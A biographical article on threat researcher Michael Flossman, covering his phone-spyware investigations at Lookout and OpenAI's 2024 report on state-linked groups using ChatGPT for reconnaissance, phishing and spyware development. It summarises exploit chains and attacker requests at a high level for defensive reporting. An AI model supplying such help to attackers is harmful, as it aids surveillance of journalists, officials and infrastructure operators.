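# Michael Flossman: from phone spyware research at Lookout to threat intelligence at OpenAI

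## Flossman's career and what the public record shows

Michael Flossman is a security researcher who investigates hackers. In October 2025 he led the threat intelligence engineering team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Threat intelligence means finding out who is attacking, with what tools and against whom, so that defenders can stop the attacks. Flossman has co-written two of OpenAI's reports on how criminals and governments misuse its models. Earlier he was Head of Threat Intelligence at Lookout, a mobile security company, where he specialised in phone spyware.

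The public record of his career is limited to a few conference and company biographies, some bylines, and short quotations in the press. Most of the investigations were team efforts, so it is often possible to establish that he worked on a case, but rarely which part of it was his.

### What a threat intelligence researcher does

Security researchers use the term "threat actor" for anyone who carries out hacking, fraud or covert influence, from a lone criminal to a government unit. An investigation usually starts from a trace such as a suspicious app or a deceptive email. If the trace is malware (software written to do harm), the researcher takes the program apart to learn what it does, which is called reverse engineering. Much of Flossman's work before OpenAI concerned surveillanceware, which secretly collects messages, calls, location, files and other data from a phone. Surveillanceware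 sends this data to a command-and-control server, which the attackers also use to direct the infected devices. The server's address can lead a researcher to other malicious apps that contact it.

Attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, is harder, and careful researchers state how confident they are in it. Shared code, reused servers and the choice of victims count as evidence. "State-linked" means that evidence connects the activity to a government, without proof that the government ordered it. Facebook's *Taking Action Against Hackers in Palestine* (2021) shows the usual caution. It reports only "links" between one hacking group and the Preventive Security Service, the Palestinian Authority's internal intelligence organisation.

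An investigating company's response depends on what it controls. In the 2021 case, Facebook closed the hackers' accounts, blocked their web domains and warned the people it believed they had targeted. It also published hashes of the malware, digital fingerprints that let other companies recognise the same files.

Spear phishing and influence operations come up repeatedly in Flossman's later work at OpenAI. Spear phishing means sending deceptive messages, written for particular people, to make them open malware or give up passwords. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Flossman's best-known public statement depends on the phrase "new capabilities", which here means things an attacker could not have done with publicly available tools that do not use AI, so producing a familiar sort of phishing email in one minute instead of thirty does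 not qualify.

### Lookout

Flossman was working with Lookout's research team by August 2016. That month, Marczak and Scott-Railton (2016) thanked him and five others at Lookout for helping investigate iPhone spyware used against a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates. The acknowledgment appears in *The Million Dollar Dissident*, their report for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

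He held at least two titles at Lookout. His speaker biography on RSA Conference's *Michael Flossman* page calls him Head of Threat Intelligence in the heading but Security Researcher in the text. Lookout's *Michael Flossman* page has nearly the same text, with the senior title in place of the junior one. The most likely explanation is that he was promoted and the conference updated only the heading. Neither page is dated, but he had the senior role by Black Hat Europe 2018. Black Hat's *Michael Flossman* biography describes him as head of Lookout's threat intelligence services, responsible for discovering and analysing mobile threats used in targeted attacks.

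All three biographies list much the same skills, several of which are used to attack systems. Penetration testing is breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. Vulnerability research is searching for exploitable flaws in software. Incident response, a defensive skill, is containing a break-in and reconstructing how it happened. Flossman had also built prototypes of automated analysis tools, which is closer to engineering than to investigation and may be relevant to the team he later ran.

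Lookout's page credits Flossman with eleven articles, ten about phone spyware and one about Marcher, a program that steals banking passwords. The summaries mostly attribute the discoveries to "Lookout researchers", so the list is good evidence that he wrote about the cases but weaker evidence that he made the discoveries himself. Black Hat's biography similarly describes him as "tracking and writing about" several surveillance tools, including Pegasus and Dark Caracal, neither of which appears in the titles or summaries of his articles on Lookout's site.

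### The Arid Viper paper of April 2021

Flossman next appears in a dated source in April 2021, on a paper about a hacking group that Facebook was trying to remove from its platform. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, cites the paper as *Technical Paper // Taking Action Against Arid Viper*. The citation, which the security firm Glexia reproduces in its *S1126*, lists "Flossman, M." and "Scott, M." as authors. The paper was the detailed companion to Facebook's public announcement, so Flossman probably worked at Facebook, though the citation doesn't include his employer or job title.

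Arid Viper has been active since at least 2014, mostly in the Middle East, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *APT-C-23* (2024). In the campaign that Facebook described, the hackers worked from Palestine and targeted government officials, members of the Fatah party, student groups and security forces in the same region. They ran more than a hundred websites, which hosted malware, imitated login pages to collect passwords, or served as command-and-control servers.

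The main discovery was previously unreported iPhone spyware, which Facebook named Phenakite, after a Greek word for deceiving. iPhones are hard to infect because Apple restricts where apps can come from and what they can access, and the hackers got past each restriction separately. First they tricked the victim into installing a configuration profile, a file that changes a phone's settings. The profile allowed the phone to accept a copy of the app that the hackers had signed for that one device. The app, called Magic Smile, was built on open-source code and worked as the chat program it claimed to be.

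At this stage the spyware could collect only what an ordinary app can ask permission for. To collect more, it needed a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions by exploiting a flaw in the phone's software. The hackers built a publicly available jailbreak, Osiris, into the app, along with the exploit it relied on. Phenakite could then copy text messages, contacts, documents and WhatsApp media, record phone calls, and take pictures and video. It could also send people to fake Facebook and iCloud login pages.

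Arid Viper's iPhone spyware, Phenakite, seems to have reached few people. The technical paper concluded that the group had used it sparingly, and a Facebook representative told reporters that the company would notify just under 50 people about the group's activity as a whole, according to Vice's *Facebook Catches Palestinian Hackers Targeting Users With Malware*. The hackers had been distributing Phenakite through a third-party Chinese app development site. They lost that route when several developer certificates were revoked after Facebook shared its findings with industry partners, and they then tried to set up their own distribution system.

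Facebook concluded from the case that custom iPhone spyware was coming within reach of groups it considered less sophisticated. This was in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the hardest part of the attack was publicly available. Any claim that AI has given hackers something new has to be compared with what they could already build from public parts, and Phenakite is a fair example of how much they could build.

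The Facebook paper on Arid Viper's later activity also continued work that Flossman had begun at Lookout. Facebook found that the group's Android malware had many similarities with FrozenCell, a surveillance tool that appears in his list of Lookout articles. MITRE ATT&CK now attributes both FrozenCell and Desert Scorpion, another tool he wrote about at Lookout, to Arid Viper.

The biographies do not give the date he left Lookout, and the paper's citation does not show how long he worked at Facebook or in what role. His name next appears in the public record three and a half years later, at OpenAI.

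### OpenAI

Flossman was at OpenAI by October 2024. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says it has disrupted 20-plus foreign influence networks in past year* describes him as "a member of the company's technical staff" and as co-author of its new threat report with Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator. The Washington Times (2024) also credits the report to the two men. OpenAI gives the title "member of technical staff" to engineers and researchers of very different seniority, so the title reveals little about his position.

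A year later, in its October 2025 article *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, the American news network Scripps News described him more specifically as the person "who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team". He may have been promoted in between, or he may have had the same job all along under the vaguer title.

The same article places Nimmo on the intelligence and investigations team, as does OpenAI's biography of him for *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), an online event it held the same month. Flossman and Nimmo sign reports together but seem to belong to different teams. OpenAI has not published a chart of how the teams relate. The best guide is OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, whose title nearly matches the name Scripps News gave for Flossman's team. OpenAI lists the job under Security and, in the advertisement, calls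 the wider group the Threat Intelligence team.

That team defends OpenAI's staff, research and computer systems against intruders, and it looks for people who misuse the company's models to attack others. A single case can involve both duties. For example, CyberScoop's article on the 2024 report describes a China-linked network that used OpenAI's tools to write spear phishing emails and then sent them to OpenAI's employees.

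An investigator on the team follows a case from the first ambiguous signal to a finding that the company can act on. The evidence includes OpenAI's internal telemetry (automatic records of activity on its systems), public information, data from outside vendors and the output of the company's safety systems. Flossman had different evidence at Lookout, where researchers worked largely from malware and from data that the company's software gathered on phones, and had to infer what the attackers were trying to do. An AI company can read some of the attackers' requests in their own words, but it has less evidence of what they did with the answers.

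The "engineering" in the team's name refers to work that investigators are also expected to do, turning what they learn from a case into better detection and writing scripts and AI-assisted workflows that make the next case faster. They also work with the groups responsible for safety systems, product policy and integrity. The advertisement does not mention Nimmo's team. A reasonable guess is that Nimmo's team leads on influence operations and this one on hacking, since Nimmo made his name exposing election interference and troll campaigns and Flossman made his with malware.

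OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and two of them name Flossman as an author. He wrote the October 2024 report with Nimmo. OpenAI's page for the October 2025 report lists six authors, including Nimmo and Bumanglag, with Flossman third. An author list does not show who did what, but the earlier report is better evidence of Flossman's own analysis because it has only two authors. For the later report, there are at least his remarks to reporters, quoted by Scripps News, summarizing the cases OpenAI had disrupted.

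The report in between, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), was released in February 2025 and lists four authors, but Flossman is not one of them. The web page for the June 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists no authors, so it does not show whether he was involved. By February 2026 the web page credited only the company (OpenAI, 2026), so his absence from it is no sign that he had left or moved to other work. The latest dated statement of his role is the Scripps News article of October 2025, which cannot establish whether he still leads the team at the end of 2026.

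## Investigations of phone spyware at Lookout

Flossman worked on four major spyware investigations at Lookout between 2016 and 2018. The first concerned a program that broke into iPhones through flaws unknown to Apple. In the other three, the attackers mostly got into phones by persuading people to install an app. His credited role ranges from a line in the acknowledgements to sole authorship.

### Pegasus and Chrysaor

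On 10 and 11 August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages, each with a link, promising "new secrets" about prisoners tortured in the country's jails. Attackers had already tried two other commercial spyware products on Mansoor, in 2011 and 2012, and he forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab instead of tapping the link. Marczak and Scott-Railton recognised the link's domain from earlier research, in which they had connected it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments. They opened the link on their own iPhone and watched unknown software install itself.

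Citizen Lab brought in Lookout on 12 August. Three days later the two teams reported the flaws to Apple, which released a fix on 25 August, according to Lookout's *Technical Analysis of Pegasus Spyware*. The attack combined three zero-days, flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. The first, in the software that Safari uses to display web pages, let the attackers run their own code as soon as the victim opened the link. To take over the whole phone, they had to attack the kernel, the core of the operating system. iPhones load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory to make this difficult, but the second flaw revealed the location. The third let the attackers corrupt the kernel's memory and jailbreak the phone, which then downloaded NSO's spyware, Pegasus. The victim would have noticed only that the browser had closed.

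Pegasus collected passwords, contacts, locations, emails and calls, and it could switch on the microphone and camera. It also inserted code into messaging apps already on the phone, such as WhatsApp and Viber, and copied messages before the apps encrypted them. Lookout put the average price of Pegasus at more than $25,000 per target.

The evidence that NSO made the spyware was strong, since both the program and the web domains were linked to the company. Marczak and Scott-Railton had less direct evidence about who used it on Mansoor. They named the UAE government as the likely operator because NSO sold Pegasus only to governments, the attack was costly, and the UAE was already known to have targeted him. Flossman co-wrote Lookout's analysis with five others and is one of the six Lookout employees whom Citizen Lab thanked, but neither document describes what each person did.

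NSO also advertised an Android version, and Lookout searched for it in the data its software gathered from phones. Ruthven and Blaich describe the search in *Fighting Targeted Malware in the Mobile Ecosystem*. A spy tool built for a handful of targets should be extremely rare, so Lookout began with apps that were not in any app store or public malware collection. It then looked for connections between those apps and the phones on which it had detected Pegasus, such as shared accounts, countries or behaviour.

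Lookout passed the resulting list to Google, which could check far more phones. Google searched for more apps using signing certificates, which identify an app's developer. If two rare certificates were on the same infected phone, Google's staff examined the apps signed with them and then looked for other phones that had those apps. Google's *An Investigation of Chrysaor Malware on Android* (2017) reports that the company found the spyware, which it named Chrysaor, on fewer than three dozen of the more than 1.4 billion phones its security service covered. Lookout reported that the infected phones were in Israel, Georgia, Mexico, Turkey, the UAE and other countries. Google disabled the spyware on them and warned their owners.

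Chrysaor was never in Google Play. Google believed the attackers had persuaded chosen targets to download it, though Lookout's *Pegasus for Android* (2017) lists the method of infection as unknown. The samples the two companies studied used publicly known exploits to take control of the phone. If those failed, Chrysaor could still ask for permissions like an ordinary app and steal whatever data they gave it access to. It recorded keystrokes, and it could silently answer a call so that the caller could listen to the room. Lookout attributed it to NSO largely because it resembled the iPhone version. For example, both versions took commands from text messages disguised as Google verification codes. Flossman's role is less clear than in the iPhone case, because *Pegasus for Android* has no named authors and its acknowledgments list him among ten Lookout employees.

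### Dark Caracal

The next investigation followed up on an espionage campaign against critics of Kazakhstan's government, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, had described in August 2016. EFF had seen signs that the attackers also had Android spyware but could not find a copy. Lookout found the spyware in May 2017, and the two organisations traced it to a group they called Dark Caracal. They published their results in Lookout's *Dark Caracal* (2018). Flossman contributed to it with his Lookout colleagues Andrew Blaich, Apurva Kumar and Jeremy Richards, and with Cooper Quintin and Eva Galperin of EFF.

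Dark Caracal added its spyware to working copies of Signal, WhatsApp and other apps, several of which people install to protect their privacy. It used Facebook groups and WhatsApp messages to send people links to a website that imitated an app store. The spyware mostly used the permissions people granted when they installed the app, so it did not need to exploit a flaw in the phone. A messaging app has good reasons to ask for the microphone, camera and contacts, so these requests probably aroused little suspicion. The genuine versions of Signal and WhatsApp remained secure, as EFF's *Dark Caracal Good News and Bad News* (2018) explained.

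The researchers could see what the group had stolen because its operators had left a command-and-control server open to the public. The server held 81 gigabytes of data, 48 from Android phones and 33 from Windows computers. The data included more than 486,000 text messages, some containing login codes that still worked, and about 150,000 call records. It also included screenshots from one Windows computer that showed how its owner spent his evenings at home.

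Across all the servers they found, Lookout and EFF counted hundreds of gigabytes of data from thousands of victims in at least 21 countries. The victims included soldiers, activists, journalists, lawyers and medical staff. Lookout's figures for the six Android campaigns add up to only about 600 phones that likely belonged to victims, so most of the victims were presumably using Windows or had their data on other servers.

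To identify the operators, Lookout searched for the phones the operators had used to test their spyware. These phones stood out because they contained almost no real messages or contacts and had similar accounts. The spyware had also recorded the Wi-Fi networks around them. A public map showed one of these networks near a building in Beirut that belongs to the General Directorate of General Security, a Lebanese intelligence agency. Someone had also logged in to manage the server from three internet addresses belonging to Lebanon's state-owned telecoms company. Two of these addresses led to a spot just south of the building, but Lookout thought this was probably a telecoms hub, which would also serve nearby buildings.

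The Wi-Fi data is good evidence of where the operators worked but weaker evidence of who employed them. Lookout concluded only that the agency was probably "associated with or directly supporting" them. Several hacking groups seemed to share the same servers, which made it easy to misidentify who was responsible. EFF acknowledged that its 2016 report had wrongly blamed an Indian security company for spying from these servers.

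Dark Caracal kept operating after it was exposed. EFF's *Uncle Sow* reported a new campaign that had been running since March 2022 and had infected more than 700 computers in Central and South America. EFF now called Dark Caracal a "cyber mercenary group", which is compatible with the earlier account if the Lebanese agency was one client among several.

### FrozenCell and Desert Scorpion

Flossman is the only named author of Lookout's *FrozenCell* (2017), so it is the best evidence of his own work at the company. Twelve days before its publication, he discussed the spyware in *Mobile APTs* (Flossman, 2017), a talk at the security conference DerbyCon.

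FrozenCell posed as an update to Facebook, WhatsApp or another chat app. One version copied an app that Palestinian and Jordanian students used for their final school exams. Once installed, FrozenCell recorded phone calls, tracked the phone's location, and collected text messages, contacts, pictures and office documents. The likely targets were Palestinian government employees, members of the security services, students and people connected with the Fatah party. Flossman inferred this partly from fake documents that the same attackers had sent to Windows users, whose titles would interest people involved in Palestinian politics. Location data from infected phones was concentrated in Gaza, though he warned that some of it might have come from the attackers' own test devices.

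As with Dark Caracal, the attackers had left a server exposed. It was one of more than 37 that they used, and Lookout found 561 megabytes of data there from 24 phones, mainly recorded calls. One document listed the names, dates of birth and passport numbers of 484 people. The attackers had protected the files with passwords, a different one for most phones, but they had derived each password from details of the phone that also appeared in the folder's name. Lookout worked out the rule, generated the passwords automatically and opened all the files.

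Six months later Flossman and Blaich wrote Lookout's *New Surveillanceware in Google Play Targeting Middle East* (2018), about a related program called Desert Scorpion. This time the attackers had got a chat app called Dardesh into Google's official store. The store version did not contain the spying functions, so anyone checking it before it was released would have had little to find. Once someone had installed Dardesh and started using it, the app downloaded a second program, disguised as a settings tool, which could record calls, video and nearby conversations. Google removed Dardesh after Lookout reported it. The blogger Dissent (2018), in *Hamas-linked spyware targeting Palestinians removed from Google Play store*, quoted a news report that put the number of targets at more than 100.

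Lookout connected the two programs through a Facebook profile whose owner had promoted Dardesh and posted links to FrozenCell. The servers for both programs also had similar internet addresses. Lookout concluded that one group probably operated both programs and may have developed them. It called the group APT-C-23, another name for Arid Viper. Facebook's finding in 2021 that Arid Viper's Android tools resembled FrozenCell later supported the connection.

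The group's sponsor is much less certain. CyberScoop's article on FrozenCell reported that some analysts believe the group is linked to Hamas. Lookout did not make that claim in either of its articles, and Facebook said in 2021 that it could not conclusively confirm the link, according to Vice.

### Stealth Mango and Tangelo

In May 2018 Lookout exposed two spyware programs it called Stealth Mango, for Android, and Tangelo, for iPhones. Flossman, Blaich, Kumar and Robert Nickle were the four contributors to the full report, Lookout's *Stealth Mango & Tangelo*. Flossman and Blaich also wrote a shorter article, Lookout's *Stealth Mango and Tangelo* (2018), and presented the case at the Black Hat USA conference that August, as described in CISO Platform's *Stealth Mango and the Prevalence of Mobile Surveillanceware* (2018). Blaich, who was Lookout's Head of Device Intelligence, is named alongside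 Flossman more often than any other colleague.

The attackers used fake Facebook profiles to befriend their targets, then sent them to an imitation Android app store. When Microsoft, which hosted the site, asked the attackers to remove the spyware, they complied and then uploaded a newer version. Microsoft eventually suspended the account. The attackers may also have had physical access to some phones. Lookout found a packing slip among the stolen files, addressed to what looked like a repair shop, with the name of someone who appeared elsewhere in the data.

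Lookout examined more than 15 gigabytes of stolen material, about four-fifths of it images. The material included a letter from US Central Command to a senior Afghan defence official, travel details of German and Australian diplomats, and photographs of passports taken at or near Kandahar airport. Most of the victims seem to have been Pakistani officials and military officers, with smaller numbers in Afghanistan, India, Iraq and the UAE. C4ISRNET's *How a fake app store fooled US officials* (2018) also presented American, Australian and British diplomats as targets, but according to Lookout's report, the attackers did not target them and picked up their data from the phones of people the diplomats had dealt with.

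Tangelo, the iPhone program, worked only on phones that someone had already jailbroken, and Lookout could not establish that the attackers had ever used it on a victim. Almost half of the stolen photographs that recorded a phone model were taken with iPhones, but people with uninfected iPhones could have sent them to someone whose Android phone was infected.

Lookout learned more about the developers than about the customer, because the developers had tested the spyware on their own phones, which uploaded their identity cards, job references and private conversations to the exposed server. In some recordings they seemed to be demonstrating the product to possible buyers. They belonged to a freelance group that advertised its services for $50 an hour and said it had staff in Pakistan, India and the United States. Lookout also connected them to consumer spyware, which people buy to monitor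 a partner or child.

Lookout believed members of the Pakistani military ran the campaign, but the published evidence for this is limited. Someone had connected to the server from one district of Islamabad, but Lookout could not tell whether that person was an administrator. The targets fit a Pakistani intelligence operation, and Lookout thought the same people were behind two earlier campaigns, Op C Major and Transparent Tribe.

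### Other cases

Flossman's other articles for Lookout cover ViperRAT, which targeted Israeli soldiers; JadeRAT, which may have had a government sponsor; and Titan, which Lookout linked to the hacking group Tropic Trooper. He also wrote about SonicSpy, a family of more than a thousand spyware apps whose maker was probably in Iraq.

At Black Hat Europe in December 2018, he and Kristin Del Rosso, a security intelligence engineer on his team, gave a talk about the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported the Assad government. In *Under the SEA*, Del Rosso and Flossman (2018) described SilverHawk, a spyware family that the group had hidden in more than 30 fake versions of apps such as Telegram and Microsoft Word. They attributed it to the group "with high certainty", stronger language than Lookout had used about the sponsors of Dark Caracal or Stealth Mango. They had also traced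 servers to th3pro, one of the group's best-known members, who was on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals.

### How the investigations worked

Lookout's researchers sometimes found hints in the spyware's code of who had written it. Dark Caracal's Android and Windows programs used the same unusual pair of characters to separate their commands. Lookout thought that one person might have written both, or that one author had copied the other. Such evidence is suggestive at best, because programmers often borrow code, and the Stealth Mango developers apparently sold similar code to several customers.

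Lookout also found clues in Dark Caracal's servers. The operators preferred an uncommon combination of server software, so Lookout searched their hosting company's network for other machines running it. The operators had also left a status page switched on, which showed the internet addresses of everyone connected to the server. The researchers checked it repeatedly and collected the addresses of infected devices and administrators.

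On the Stealth Mango server, Lookout's researchers found stolen usernames and passwords for databases and other services. They decided that using them would go beyond what American computer crime law allowed, so they analysed only files that anyone could have downloaded. The FrozenCell files were also publicly accessible, but Lookout had to reconstruct the passwords to read them.

This dependence on attackers' mistakes probably affects which groups researchers find. Three of the four investigations relied heavily on servers that the operators had left unsecured, and a more careful group with the same tools might have gone unnoticed. Researchers found Pegasus because Mansoor was suspicious of a text message. Its Android version had spied on people for some time before Lookout and Google found it, and the samples they analysed dated from 2014.

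## The October 2024 report with Ben Nimmo

Ben Nimmo, Flossman's co-author, came to threat intelligence from languages and journalism. He studied medieval literature, reported from the Baltic states for a German news agency and became a NATO press officer in 2011, according to a Washington Post profile reprinted by the Sun Journal. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, he began studying influence operations full time. He co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online deception, and then became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social media networks. Facebook hired him in February 2021 to lead its global threat investigations. The Arid Viper paper came out two months later, so he and Flossman may already have been colleagues at Facebook. Nimmo joined OpenAI in February 2024.

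*Influence and cyber operations*, Nimmo and Flossman's report for OpenAI, came out on 9 October 2024, just under four weeks before the US presidential election. OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of that year, some of which it had already made public. The report presents eleven case studies. Three are about hacking, and the other eight are mostly about influence operations and include a gambling spam network and a hoax. The findings cover how attackers used the models of that time, such as GPT-4o.

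### Method

Each case study has sections on the actor (who was responsible), the behavior (what they did, on OpenAI's services and elsewhere) and the completions. A completion is the text a model produces in reply to a prompt. In practice, this section covers what the attackers asked for and, in the influence cases, what they got and where they posted it. Nimmo and Flossman adapted the scheme from one they credited to Graphika, which has "content" in place of completions.

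For the hacking cases, they also sorted the attackers' requests into categories from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Microsoft and OpenAI had investigated several state-linked hacking groups, and Microsoft had proposed nine categories for MITRE ATT&CK. "Reconnaissance", for example, means using a language model to research possible targets and their technology. Other categories cover writing scripts, developing malware, deceiving people, looking for flaws in software and evading detection.

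Shared categories help companies compare cases, but they show little about how serious a request was. For example, asking which industrial routers are common in a country and asking for a router's default password both count as reconnaissance. The report's tables also leave out the model's replies, so readers cannot tell which requests the model refused.

### SweetSpecter

In May 2024 OpenAI received a tip that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter was sending spear phishing emails to its employees. Nimmo and Flossman did not name the source, but Proofpoint, an email security company, confirmed to CyberScoop that it had contacted OpenAI about the emails.

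The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems". Anyone who opened it would have seen a document full of error messages while malware ran in the background. The malware could take screenshots, steal data and carry out the attackers' commands. OpenAI's security systems stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts.

*Artificial Sweetener*, Proofpoint's own report on the campaign, lists fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. Its evidence for a Chinese connection was limited to traces of the Chinese language and the malware itself, a variant of a tool that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use.

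OpenAI then examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that also used it. The account users asked about known software flaws, ways to attack a car manufacturer's systems, and code for sending text messages automatically. They also asked which subjects would interest government employees and which attachment names would get past filters. CyberScoop reported that the group had used OpenAI's tools to write the emails to OpenAI's staff, but Nimmo and Flossman did not make that claim. Their examples of help with deception concerned government employees and a job recruitment message.

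OpenAI's security teams used ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise what the attackers had written. Nimmo told reporters that new AI tools had cut some steps of the company's investigations from days to minutes, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024).

### CyberAv3ngers

Public reports have linked the hacking group CyberAv3ngers to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces. The group attacks programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run machinery in places such as waterworks and power stations. Nimmo and Flossman cited two attacks, one on a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, and one that disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days that December. Such attacks often require little skill because many controllers still have default or weak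 passwords or well-documented flaws.

The group asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices, lists of electricity companies and commonly used routers in Jordan, and help with scripts that search for vulnerable equipment. It also asked how to disguise malicious code and how to extract passwords from a computer, which attackers normally do after breaking in. Nimmo and Flossman pointed out that attackers would once have found much of this information with a search engine.

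OpenAI may have learned more from these conversations than the attackers did. The group's known targets were usually connected to Israel, the United States or Ireland, but some of its questions suggested an interest in Jordan and Central Europe. It also asked about software and equipment that earlier public reports on the group had not covered.

CyberAv3ngers remained active. In November 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the group had spent 18 months building tools to tamper with controllers at American water utilities and falsify the readings operators see, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The attackers still didn't need an unknown flaw, because they could reach the controllers directly over the internet.

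### STORM-0817

At Lookout, Flossman had investigated Android spyware that attackers were already using. At OpenAI, the company could watch STORM-0817, a group based in Iran, develop Android spyware because its members pasted parts of their code into ChatGPT to get help with errors. OpenAI believed that nobody had publicly identified the group as a user of AI before.

The code showed that they wanted to steal contacts, call records, screenshots, browsing history, the phone's location and a list of its apps. The spyware could also copy pictures and documents from the phone's storage, including files received through the messaging apps WhatsApp and IMO. Encryption in those apps would not have protected the files, since the spyware could read them once the phone had saved them.

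Nimmo and Flossman called the program "relatively rudimentary". The abilities they listed do not include recording phone calls, which FrozenCell could do in 2017. They published the internal names of two apps that contained the code. One name begins with "com.example", a placeholder that programmers normally replace before releasing an app, and the other ends in "ashpazi", the Persian word for cooking. The first was probably a test version and the second would probably have posed as a recipe app, though Nimmo and Flossman did not comment on the names.

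STORM-0817 also asked for help with its command-and-control server. OpenAI learned from these requests which software the server ran, the group's test domain, and the names of some of the server's files. The file names match the data that the spyware collected, with separate files for contacts, call records and PDFs. Lookout had usually found such details on servers that already held real victims' data, but STORM-0817's system was not yet fully operational.

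The group was also testing a separate tool on real people. Given an Instagram username, this scraper, a program that automatically collects information from web pages, tried to retrieve details of everyone who followed the account. One person they tested it on appeared to be an Iranian journalist who had criticised the government. Nimmo and Flossman did not report any attempt to infect the journalist's phone, but a list of followers could have led the group to the journalist's friends, readers and perhaps sources.

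STORM-0817 also used ChatGPT to translate the LinkedIn profiles of staff at Pakistan's National Center for Cyber Security into Persian. It researched a cybercrime laboratory at Air University, which supports the Pakistani military. The translations suggest that the profiles were for Persian-speaking readers, which fits an Iranian operation. However, OpenAI relied on a source it did not name to attribute the activity to STORM-0817 in particular.

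OpenAI closed the accounts and shared technical details with other companies, which could then look for the apps and the server. Nimmo and Flossman reported no victims of the spyware. The group could still have finished its work without ChatGPT. Nimmo and Flossman judged that the models had given it only limited help beyond what non-AI tools already offered.

### What an AI company can see

All three hacking investigations began with tips from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's investigators found four of the other eight cases themselves and followed up on published research or news in the remaining four. The hacking cases are therefore good evidence that OpenAI could investigate attackers after a tip, but not that it could find them unaided. A hacking group that no outside researcher had noticed could have used ChatGPT without appearing in the report.

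Nimmo and Flossman argued that AI companies have a useful view of operations because attackers mostly used the models in a middle phase, after acquiring internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before releasing the finished malware or posts. "Upstream" providers, such as email companies, can see the preparations, and "downstream" platforms, such as social networks, can see the results. An AI company may see the work in between, as OpenAI did when STORM-0817 asked for help with unfinished code.

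Their best example is an Iranian influence operation called STORM-2035, which is unrelated to STORM-0817 despite the similar name. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of its websites. OpenAI used that information to find the operators' ChatGPT accounts, and discovered that they were also writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted people in Scotland. Linking the two operations, which nobody had done publicly before, took information from all three companies.

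Nimmo had made a similar argument in earlier work. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023), Nimmo and Hutchins divided hacking, scams and influence operations into the same ten phases so that investigators in different fields could compare them. Their sequence starts earlier than most such models because an attacker usually needs an internet connection and accounts before researching a target. They also argued that no single team can see a whole operation, and that a detail that seems minor to one team might solve another team's case.

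A company that sees the middle phase of an operation still misses a good deal. For example, OpenAI could not confirm whether the gambling spammers had sent the private messages they generated. Attackers can also switch to another company's models. An operation that OpenAI called A2Z, which mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan, relied on AI so heavily that its known social media accounts stopped posting for weeks after OpenAI blocked it in June 2024. Some resumed in late August, with a few posts that looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models. A year later Nimmo described an operation, apparently the same one, that had moved to Anthropic's models before Anthropic banned it too.

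### No "meaningful breakthroughs"

Nimmo and Flossman reported that attackers were still experimenting and had made no "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating substantially new malware or attracting viral audiences. Microsoft had similarly concluded in February 2024 that it and OpenAI had not yet seen particularly novel attacks that used AI. US intelligence officials took a similar view of foreign propaganda. In September 2024 one of them called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not a revolutionary influence tool", according to CyberScoop.

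The evidence was stronger for influence operations than for hacking. Nimmo and Flossman rated the influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had developed at Graphika. It runs from 1, for an operation that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. None of the election-related operations scored above 2, and outside researchers could check much of the evidence from how few likes and shares the posts received. The hacking cases had no such scale. Nimmo and Flossman compared the model's help with what attackers could already get from public tools without AI, and readers had to trust that comparison because the conversations with the model were private.

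Some researchers doubted that OpenAI was a neutral judge. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told The Washington Post that Nimmo had "certain incentives to downplay the impact" because he worked for a corporation. This is a reasonable concern about motive, but it doesn't identify an error in the report. Clemson researchers had supplied the lead for one of the report's cases, a network that posted about Rwanda's election. The report's more serious limitation is that its hacking cases are few and all from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what attackers could do with later models.

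The case that spread furthest on social media was a hoax about AI. On 18 June 2024 an account on X posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian troll had run out of credits for GPT-4o. It included an instruction in Russian to argue for Donald Trump. OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message, which contained invalid code and got the model's name wrong. Someone, probably in the United States, seems to have written it by hand. The same account had earlier used OpenAI's models to start arguments about subjects such as motorcycles and whether the world is flat. The original post received three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Nimmo and Flossman placed the hoax at the upper end of category 3, higher than any of the operations that had used AI to deceive people.

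### Who wrote what

The report does not show how Nimmo and Flossman divided the work. OpenAI later put the hacking cases on separate web pages, such as *STORM-0817* (2024), which credit only the company. The Washington Post described the Android malware case but did not mention Flossman, and it called the document "Nimmo's report".

Flossman probably led the work on the hacking cases and Nimmo the work on the influence cases. STORM-0817 was building the kind of Android spyware that Flossman had studied at Lookout, and Nimmo told the Post he was not "a techie by any stretch of the imagination".

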